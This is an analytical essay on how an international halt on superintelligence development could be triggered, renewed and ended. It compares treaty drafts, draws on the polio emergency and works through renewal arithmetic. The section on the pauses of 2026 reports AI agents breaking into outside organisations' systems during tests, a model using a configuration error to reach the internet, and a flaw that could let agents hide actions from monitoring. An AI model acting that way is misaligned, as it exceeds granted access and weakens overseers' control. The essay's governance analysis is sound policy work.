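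*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and colleagues, 2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that countries immediately set up laws and institutions strong enough to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International bodies would then keep the system stable, and scientists would work out how to build powerful AI that remains under human control. The 20 years are a minimum the measures are meant to last, not an expiry date, and the outline of the three phases does not cover what would happen afterwards.

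The shortest proposal, which also has the widest support, is a statement published on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific agreement that the work would be safe and under control, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The two conditions are a minimum, so governments could keep the ban even after both were met.

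| | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | MIRI draft agreement | *A Narrow Path* | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Safety institutes find an unacceptable risk in a model | None; limits apply from entry into force | None; measures start at once | None |
| Who decides | Safety institutes judge, states enforce | A council of the US and China, which may add members | National governments, then international bodies | Not stated |
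| Duration | Not stated | Unlimited | Meant to hold for 20 years | Until at least both conditions are met |
| Review | Of the computing limit, not of a pause | Every three years | Not in the outline | Not stated |
| Conditions for lifting | Not stated | Suggested, but not in the articles | Not in the outline | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| Vote needed to lift | Not stated | Consensus of the council | Not in the outline | Not stated |
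| Main gap | How a pause ends | Who judges that the problem is solved | What follows the 20 years | Who measures consensus and buy-in |

Older drafts have similar gaps. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the computing limit. The main reason for the review is that better algorithms would let developers build dangerous systems with less computing power, so it is more likely to tighten the limit than to end it. Another proposal, which Scholefield and colleagues describe, would ban development above an unacceptable level of risk until "adequate safety and control mechanisms become available", but includes no test of adequacy.

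There is good reason to leave open the technical standard for ending a halt. The safety methods that might justify lifting one have not been invented, and a detailed condition drafted today might rule out the right method or let through a bad one. A treaty could instead create a body to judge the evidence when it arrives. But these texts also leave out the procedure, and negotiators can decide now who will assess the evidence, how often, and what majority can end the halt.

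### How the MIRI draft could end

The MIRI draft is the only one of the four with a full procedure, so it is possible to trace what would happen. Suppose that the agreement has been in force for 15 years. American scientists are convinced that they can build superintelligence safely, and the Chinese government is not. The United States would have these options:

1. It could propose an amendment. Amendments need the consensus of the council, so a Chinese refusal would settle the matter.
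2. It could ask the technical body to raise the computing limit or to grant an exemption for a particular project. China could veto either.
3. It could argue its case at the next review conference. Every party may attend, but the conference only assesses how the agreement is working, and the power to amend stays with the council.
4. It could withdraw with 12 months' notice, if it decided that "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. The remaining parties could still use force against its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence.

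The halt would therefore end when both governments wanted it to, or when the agreement collapsed. Scher and colleagues intend this because they want a text that resists short-term pressure and allows for a long halt, even if leaders later thought a shorter one acceptable.

The draft's one short deadline applies to emergency changes to the computing limits. The head of the technical body can make these changes immediately when waiting would create a security risk, but they lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. The halt itself continues by default, much as the polio emergency does even though its recommendations lapse unless WHO renews them.

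The exemptions may allow the halt to end more gradually. The technical body can authorise larger training runs for safety evaluations, medical technology and other uses it considers safe. Researchers could use these runs to build the years-long record that Scher and colleagues have in mind, and governments could relax the limits in steps rather than end the halt with a single decision. But the United States or China could still veto each step.

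Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement may not last as long as it needs to. Countries outside it could build superintelligence, or members could do so in secret. Leaders who suspected this might have to choose between the risk of a covert project and the risk of leaving the agreement to race ahead themselves. If they chose to race, the halt would end because governments no longer trusted it, regardless of what scientists had learned about safety.

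Critics have also questioned whether such a treaty would work in China. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a deliberate search for weaknesses in ControlAI's plan, concluded that the plan relied on unrealistic assumptions about how one-party political systems function. The MIRI draft depends even more on Beijing, which could veto any relaxation.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have already paused some of their work for days or weeks at a time. During a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that for two weeks it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August.

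Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into real organisations' systems during badly configured tests. As far as I know, neither company needed an outside body's approval before resuming.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training its most capable models, and it resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

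OpenAI set its own test for resuming training. It cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, as Reuters reports in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it restarted. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but some could remain even after the agents stop finding them.

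Outside evaluators had found other weaknesses. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems conducted earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it uses in practice, but they had not verified the fixes.

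The public learned on 23 October that training had resumed 22 days earlier, a delay twice as long as the pause. A company that pauses voluntarily does not have to announce when it resumes, so other companies and governments might keep acting as if it were still paused.

These pauses were short partly because each followed a security failure that engineers could fix. OpenAI had to show that its models could no longer reach the internet, but not that they would behave well if they did. A halt that required it to show good behavior would have lasted much longer, because no company has a test for that.

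### A pledge to pause, withdrawn

Anthropic once promised more than these temporary stops. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy included a commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. This was the best-known if-then commitment by a company, and its wording suggested that development could resume once the safeguards were adequate.

Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about countries, estimating that one stopping alone gains only months. A company that pauses in a close race can gain less than that, and it may lose customers and influence over how the technology develops.

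The change still matters for anyone relying on voluntary commitments. Anthropic's duty to stop used to depend on its own safeguards, but under the new policy it also depends on how close its rivals are, which Anthropic does not control and outsiders can hardly measure. The pledge was weakest in a close race towards dangerous systems, which is when people most wanted it. The August pause shows that Anthropic was still willing to stop particular work, but it did so by choice and for a limited time.

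### Calls to slow down, and the opposition

Some industry leaders now want a slower pace without a halt. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for gaining an extra year or two. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Also in 2026, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for a slowdown.

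Fixing a halt's length in advance at an extra year or two avoids the problem of an unending halt, but the time may run out before researchers have solved anything. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty idea, a MIRI researcher objected that some plans leave only a couple of months for all the safety work. Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they think it might not be enough. They would rather agree on a long halt and shorten it later than persuade governments to extend a short one.

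Amodei's steps could also outlast the slowdown. Evaluators working inside the companies would learn more about what developers can and cannot demonstrate, and their evidence could later support a decision to stop or restart. Such evaluators would have been useful in October, when nobody outside OpenAI had checked its repairs.

Other executives are less convinced. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and said that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. His chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote on 22 November that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. He called on researchers to depart from the "default path" but did not ask them to stop.

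Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded to Wang's essay by calling on lawmakers to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. She wanted action before 2027.

President Trump is the most important opponent. He has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, which he considers "almost completely good", though he has also said that "we have to watch it". An international halt of the kind MIRI proposes would need an American president to accept binding limits, foreign inspectors at American data centres and a Chinese veto over lifting the limits. His position rules out all three for now.

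### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the United States and China nonetheless announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents. The White House promised the next exchange by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

The White House calls its AI talks with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government's announcement calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the American name does not mean that the talks are about systems smarter than humans. Readers who compare the talks with the MIRI draft could easily mistake a general discussion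 of AI for a negotiation about superintelligence.

Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would aim to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up the incident channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He also warned against illusions about their differences.

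After the talks, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from them. Neither government is known to have proposed a limit on training, a danger sign that would trigger one, or terms for lifting it.

The incident channel is the closest thing to a first step towards a conditional halt, which would need a way for one government to tell the other that it had found a danger sign. The channel could carry that message, but the recipient would have no duty to stop anything. Scher and colleagues propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and moving towards a full agreement in stages, because they accept that the political will for a halt does not yet exist.

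## What the polio record implies for an AI halt with no end date

The United States and China now have a channel for reporting AI incidents, but no agreed way to start or end a halt. Several writers have suggested the International Health Regulations as a model.

In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, an article for TIME, the legal scholar Jon Truby starts from WHO's power to declare a global health emergency and coordinate the response. He wants governments to settle in advance what counts as an AI emergency, which triggers turn a routine incident into an international alert, and who convenes the response. His definition resembles that of a PHEIC. An AI emergency would be "an extraordinary event" that risks severe cross-border harm and is more than any single country can cope with. He would also include cases of suspected AI involvement, so that officials could act before investigators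 are certain. *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, from the Centre for International Law at NUS, summarises a second TIME article, in which Truby considers how people might negotiate with a superintelligence that had escaped their control.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), a report led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, comes closer to proposing a halt. It recommends protocols under which countries could quickly suspend risky experiments, stop the deployment of a model or freeze financial flows, and suggests drawing on the experience of the IHR Emergency Committee.

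Both proposals focus on how an emergency begins. Truby wants emergency powers to be lawful, proportionate and reviewable, but he does not describe how they would end. The World Internet Conference values the committee for its speed, but the polio committee has advised renewing the emergency at every review since 2014.

Naked Capitalism's *AI and Systemic Risk* (2025) objects that Truby treats panic as the main danger, when important systems might break down in ways that nobody can readily repair. The same objection applies to how long an emergency lasts. Truby's containment measures, such as slowing high-risk AI services, suit a crisis that ends when the services come back, but a training halt would respond to a danger that persists for as long as people know how to build the system.

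Polio is also only one possible precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 literature review, describes proposals that borrow from nuclear, aviation, climate and health bodies, and several of these proposals combine parts of different bodies. The World Internet Conference warns against copying any existing institution whole, because the risks of AI spread more widely and have less clear boundaries.

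### What should set off the alarm

Chan declared the polio emergency on her own judgement, since the legal test doesn't specify a number of cases. This let her act while cases were still few, but it also let later committees find the test met at every review. In May 2026 WHO's Director-General moved faster still, declaring an Ebola emergency before convening a committee. This had never happened before, according to *ebola and international health regulations*, an article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. Many states then imposed measures that the article calls disproportionate and unsupported by scientific evidence.

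The power to act before a panel meets would be worth copying for AI, because somebody could steal or release a dangerous model within hours. But the evidence behind an alarm would be weaker. A laboratory can confirm poliovirus by sequencing it, whereas experts often disagree about what a model's test score means. A false alarm would also do far more harm. An unnecessary vaccine dose takes up an hour or so of a traveller's time, while a mistaken halt could leave data centres worth billions of dollars idle.

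A treaty could deal with this by letting a technical body order a short stop, perhaps 30 days, on credible suspicion. A wider panel would then have to make a fuller finding before the stop became a lasting halt. Truby's rule about suspected AI involvement would suit the short stop but be a poor basis for a halt of many years.

People can discuss thresholds more calmly before any model has reached them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, from July 2025, recommends that companies define tiers of risk by measurable capabilities, including at least one that no current model has reached, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Under the code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. An AI treaty would need that protection too, with a low threshold for reporting and a much higher one for a halt. The health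 regulations already separate reporting a case from declaring an emergency in this way.

### Asking for action and asking for restraint

WHO asks infected states to vaccinate, check travellers and report, whereas a halt would require developers not to train frontier models. A halt would therefore avoid one of the main causes of failure in the polio emergency, that states are often unable to do what WHO asks. Health ministries often start campaigns late because they lack money or workers, and Syria could hardly check travellers in the middle of a war. Any government can refrain from a frontier training run, and most have no company that could attempt one. Inspectors would still have to count chips and check how companies use them, but they would have far fewer places to visit than vaccinators do.

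An AI halt, however, would become harder to maintain over time. Pakistan's certificate rule still costs the government little after 12 years, and Pakistan would gain almost nothing by dropping it. Under an AI halt, chips would probably keep getting cheaper and researchers would keep finding better methods, so a company or government that broke the limit could expect a bigger reward each year for less money. If more capable systems would have brought income and scientific progress, states that complied would also give up a growing amount of both.

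A growing burden is therefore likely to be a more serious problem for a halt than for the polio emergency. Drafters could reduce it by permitting valuable uses that need no frontier training. The MIRI draft does some of this with its exemption for medical technology. Each exemption adds a boundary for inspectors to police, but governments may find it easier to maintain a halt if their citizens still benefit from AI.

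### A fixed limit loosens by itself

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation, so a limit on computation weakens if nobody changes it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a range of five to 14 months. The table shows what that would mean for a fixed limit. Each entry is how many times the limit a developer would have needed to use on the first day to match what a run at the limit could achieve later.

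| Years after governments set the limit | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 180 | 20 |
| 10 | 33,000 | 380 |

At the faster rate, a run at MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be as effective five years into the halt as a run of about 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations at the start. The draft does not require approval for runs below 10<sup>22</sup> operations. A system that needed 10<sup>24</sup> operations on the first day of the halt would need only 10<sup>22</sup> after about four and a half years at the faster rate, or almost eight at the slower one.

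The ten-year figures extend a trend from a period of open research and rapidly growing budgets, and a halt would change both, so they are not forecasts. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives another reason to expect slower progress. In its small-scale experiments, well-known innovations accounted for only a small part of the gain Epoch estimated. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over an older design grows with the scale of training, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that small models have improved much more slowly than people had assumed. A limit that keeps training small might therefore hold for longer than the table suggests.

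During a halt, developers could still combine methods that are already public, and reinforcement learning after the main training run can add abilities with relatively little computation. The MIRI draft would restrict some research as well as training, but research is harder to police than large clusters of chips, because a few people can do it with modest equipment.

Falling immunity to type 2 poliovirus is roughly parallel to the AI case, because in both the danger grows while the rules stay the same. The polio committee can respond by recommending the same measures again, and they remain as strict as before. An AI council that renewed a fixed limit would in effect be relaxing it.

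A treaty could instead lower the limit by a set percentage each year unless the parties vote to keep it unchanged. Nobody knows the right percentage, and too steep a cut would stop harmless work, so drafters could fix the schedule for only three or four years at a time. They would also have to budget for more inspectors, because a lower limit would bring more clusters under supervision, including smaller ones.

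### How much cheating the halt can survive

Partial compliance still helps against polio. So few travellers carry the virus that an official who overlooks a few missing certificates is unlikely to let a carrier through. When the virus does reach another country, health workers can contain the outbreak with vaccine, as they did in Malawi and Mozambique.

If supporters of a halt meant to prevent superintelligence are right about the danger, a single successful breach could cause the catastrophe, so compliance as patchy as it was with the polio travel measures would mean failure. A halt meant to keep models from helping amateurs make weapons could be less strict. Each additional model would add to the risk, so preventing most breaches would still save lives.

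The incentives also differ. A government that neglects polio vaccination endangers its own children first and gains no advantage over its neighbours, whereas one that secretly trained a more capable AI model might gain a lead, which would be larger if everybody else complied. WHO's approach of non-binding requests without penalties would therefore be a poor template for a halt.

Sewage tests in Karachi showed that vaccination records were misleading, and drafters of an AI halt could require a similar check. Inspectors would need a measurement that companies do not control, such as chip inventories or electricity use, in addition to the companies' own logs.

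They would also need a rule for missing evidence, such as the Afghan sewage samples that could not reach the laboratory. If a government blocks an inspection, an AI treaty could require the site to stop work until inspectors return. The government might have innocent reasons for refusing, such as protecting military secrets, and a hasty accusation could wreck the agreement. Stopping work at one site requires no accusation and is easy to reverse.

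### The arithmetic of repeated renewal

A halt that expires at short intervals has to survive many votes. If each renewal passes with probability *p*, and no vote influences another, the chance of surviving *n* renewals is *p* to the power *n*. Small risks add up quickly:

| Chance that each renewal passes | Chance of lasting ten years with quarterly renewals (40 votes) | Chance of lasting ten years with annual renewals (10 votes) |
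|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 82% | 95% |
| 99% | 67% | 90% |
| 98% | 45% | 82% |
| 95% | 13% | 60% |
| 93.6% | 7% | 52% |

The last row comes from the polio record. The first of the committee's 46 meetings led to the declaration, so the other 45 were occasions to renew it. The 46th almost certainly led to another renewal. TravelHealthPro still treated the emergency as current in November 2026, after WHO had published the statement from that meeting, but its page does not mention the decision.

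Counting that meeting, WHO has renewed the emergency 45 times without a refusal. At the usual 95% confidence level, this record is still consistent with a chance of refusal as high as 6.4% at each review, since a process with that chance would produce 45 renewals in a row about one time in 20. Without the 46th meeting, the upper limit would be about 6.6%. A halt with a 6.4% chance of refusal every quarter would probably end within three years.

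The advantage of annual over quarterly votes in the table depends on assuming that a vote is equally risky however long ago the last one took place. But halts might end because of events between votes, such as elections, discoveries or quarrels. An annual vote would then carry the whole year's risk, and the frequency of votes would make no difference, since four quarterly votes at 98% are equivalent to one annual vote at about 92%. Frequent votes are worse only if each vote creates an opportunity for bargaining, delay or accident.

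The votes are also unlikely to be independent. The same people often make successive decisions, as on the polio committee, and they see much the same evidence each time. A member who found the case for renewal convincing in January will probably find it convincing in May, and a government that has just voted against a halt will probably do so again.

This kind of dependence can make a halt last longer than the simple formula predicts. Suppose half of all possible halts have enough support to pass every vote, and the other half have a 96% chance of passing each one. The average chance of passing the first vote is 98%, as in the third row of the table. But about 60% of these halts would survive 40 votes, compared with 45% under the simple formula, because those with weaker support tend to fail early, leaving mostly halts that pass every vote.

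Dependence can also work the other way. A new president who opposes a halt, or a credible report that the other side is cheating, could turn a safe majority into a refusal overnight, with no warning in the earlier votes.

The polio record is a poor basis for estimating *p*, because most governments give up little when the emergency is renewed, and the experts who recommend renewal don't bear the burden of the measures. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would be voting on whether to extend a halt on their own AI development. If renewal required both governments to agree, and each independently did so 98% of the time, the halt would have about a 20% chance of surviving 40 quarterly votes.

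Late decisions would also matter more in an AI halt. Nobody seems to have noticed the gaps between the polio recommendations. If a training halt lapsed for even a few weeks, companies' lawyers would certainly notice, and the companies could lawfully begin new runs.

### Keeping attention when nothing happens

Attention to polio can slip when cases are few, but new cases remind ministers why the campaign exists. A successful AI halt would produce no such reminders, because its purpose is to prevent a certain kind of event from ever happening. People might forget the danger more quickly than they forget polio, while the companies and investors losing money would be aware of the halt every day.

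A halt may need less public attention than a vaccination campaign, however, because inspectors with secure legal authority and funding could keep working without it. The polio programme cut surveillance when money ran short, and inspections could be cut for the same reason. Governments could reduce that risk by funding inspectors for several years at a time, perhaps through a fee on advanced chips.

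Regularly testing the systems that remain legal and publishing the results would also help. Evidence that permitted models were becoming more dangerous would give governments a current reason to keep the halt or lower the limit. Reassuring results would strengthen the case for relaxing the halt, and its supporters would have to accept that.

### An ending that people can count

A separate panel decides whether polio is gone. Its latest report, the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *27th meeting of the Global Commission for the Certification of Eradication* (2026), covers the November 2025 meeting. Surveillance teams can count paralysed children and positive samples, and regional commissions have already certified most of the world free of wild virus.

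A falling case count does not by itself prove that wild polio is ending, as the Emergency Committee warned in 2026 before Afghan cases rose steeply. But everyone agrees on what its end would look like.

AI has no agreed measure of this kind, so drafters cannot take their exit criteria from polio. They can, however, copy the process by which individual countries leave WHO's lists. Throughout its long wait, Nigeria knew which body would decide and what evidence was missing. A government that wanted to end an AI halt would need the same information.

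Certifying polio as eradicated would not end every restriction on it. Some laboratories and other facilities will go on holding the virus, so the certification commission has a working group on containment, and there is a scheme for certifying those facilities. An AI halt could end in a similar way, with ordinary training allowed again while governments monitored the largest computing clusters.

### A halt that lapses or a halt that stays

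A treaty could make the halt expire on a fixed date unless governments renew it, or it could keep the halt in place until they lift it, as the MIRI draft does.

The main objection to a halt with no end date is that it could give lasting power to whoever runs it. The United States or China could use its veto under the MIRI draft for commercial reasons. Companies that already owned the strongest legal models would be protected from competitors with better ones. Inspectors would have permanent access to the world's large data centres. Exceptional powers can also become ordinary law, as they did in France after 2015.

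People would also lose the benefits of better systems for as long as the halt lasted. The World Internet Conference says AI plays a significant role in addressing major problems in medicine, climate and energy. If a halt delayed a drug by ten years, lifting the halt would not help the patients who had died in the meantime.

Supporters of an open-ended halt can reply that sunset clauses have a poor record of preventing entrenched power, as the renewals of American national emergencies show. They can also argue that ending a halt a year too soon is a worse mistake than keeping it a year too long. Governments can still lift a halt that has lasted too long, but a later vote would not help if somebody had already built a system that nobody can control.

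That reply gets weaker as catastrophe becomes less likely. Someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000 may reasonably care more about the delayed medicines. An oppressive inspection regime might also be hard to remove, so the mistake of halting for too long can't always be reversed.

One compromise would keep the training limit in force until governments lifted it, but let the enforcement powers most open to abuse, such as secret inspections, lapse unless governments renewed them. Another would lower the vote needed to end the halt, from unanimity in the first ten years to two thirds of a larger council after that. Those who wanted to continue the halt would then have to do more of the persuading, though a government that feared being outvoted might leave the agreement before the change.

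If drafters prefer a sunset for the whole halt, long intervals between renewals give it a better chance of lasting. Two five-year renewals that each have a 90% chance of passing give the halt an 81% chance of lasting ten years, about the same as ten annual votes at 98% each. The text should also keep the halt in force for some months if a vote is late, so that a delay alone cannot end it. This extension should happen only once, so that it does not become a way to avoid voting.

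### Separating the alarm from the lasting rules

WHO moved COVID-19 from an emergency to standing recommendations but has kept its polio measures tied to the emergency. An AI treaty could keep emergency declarations separate from lasting rules from the start. A technical body would declare an emergency and order a short halt. Governments would then have a fixed time to decide whether to bring longer-term limits into effect under rules they had already negotiated. The emergency would end whatever they decided, and the body could declare another if a new danger arose.

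Governments might lose interest once the alarm was over, as critics say they did after the first mpox emergency, and the lasting rules might then never take effect. Extending the alarm until governments agreed on the rules would recreate the standing emergency that the design is meant to avoid. It would be better for the rules to take effect automatically when the alarm ends, unless governments vote against them. This default favours caution, so governments that distrust the technical body may refuse to sign.

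### Writing the exit criteria beforehand

Parties that agree on exit criteria before a halt begins do so before anybody knows which company or country will benefit from ending it. The best argument against agreeing this early is that the parties may know too little to write good criteria. A safety standard written in 2026 could be useless in 2036, and companies might learn to satisfy its wording without making their systems safe.

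This objection is strong against a purely technical test but much weaker against a procedure. The parties could decide now who assesses the evidence, how often they must do so and what majority can lift the halt. They could also require any government that votes to extend the halt to publish its reasons and name the evidence that would change its vote. That would avoid one of the clearest faults of the polio renewals, which had no stated threshold for ending the emergency.

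Governments could make some of the minimum conditions countable, for instance by requiring that independent teams have repeated the main safety results and that inspectors have had uninterrupted access for five years. Meeting these conditions should oblige the parties to vote on lifting the halt but should not end it automatically, because safe behaviour in small systems may not carry over to larger ones. A government could vote against lifting the halt every time, but it would have to do so publicly and explain why.

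### Graded levels

Long before the recent amendments, critics of the health regulations complained that the PHEIC was the only level of alert and that WHO's assessment of events was opaque, according to *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (2020). The amendments still did not add an intermediate step between the polio emergency and its end.

Truby wants a basic severity scale for AI emergencies. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) develops a related idea for types of AI incident. It describes six phases, modelled on the course of an infectious disease, and suitable measures for each, from early-warning monitoring to audits and recertification. In the "endemic mitigated" phase, a problem persists but precautions keep it under control. If the precautions stop working, the problem can move back to the unmitigated phase.

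A category like that would suit polio and could suit AI. A halt might have one level that stops all large training, another that lets developers train approved systems under inspection, and a third that only requires them to report what they are doing. Governments could then relax the rules without declaring the danger over, and tighten them again without negotiating a new treaty. WHO's country lists already work somewhat like this.

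Graded levels have weaknesses too. Officials may settle on a middle level and stay there, as the American government did with its colour-coded terrorism alerts. Companies could also press for one small relaxation after another, each reasonable on its own, until little of the halt remained.

Both problems are easier to manage if each level has specific obligations, which the American scale mostly lacked, and if the treaty states what evidence justifies a move in either direction. The treaty could also require the council to wait a year between relaxations, so that inspectors can see the effects of each one before the next. Tightening should require a smaller majority and no waiting period, because delaying it could be far more dangerous than delaying a relaxation.
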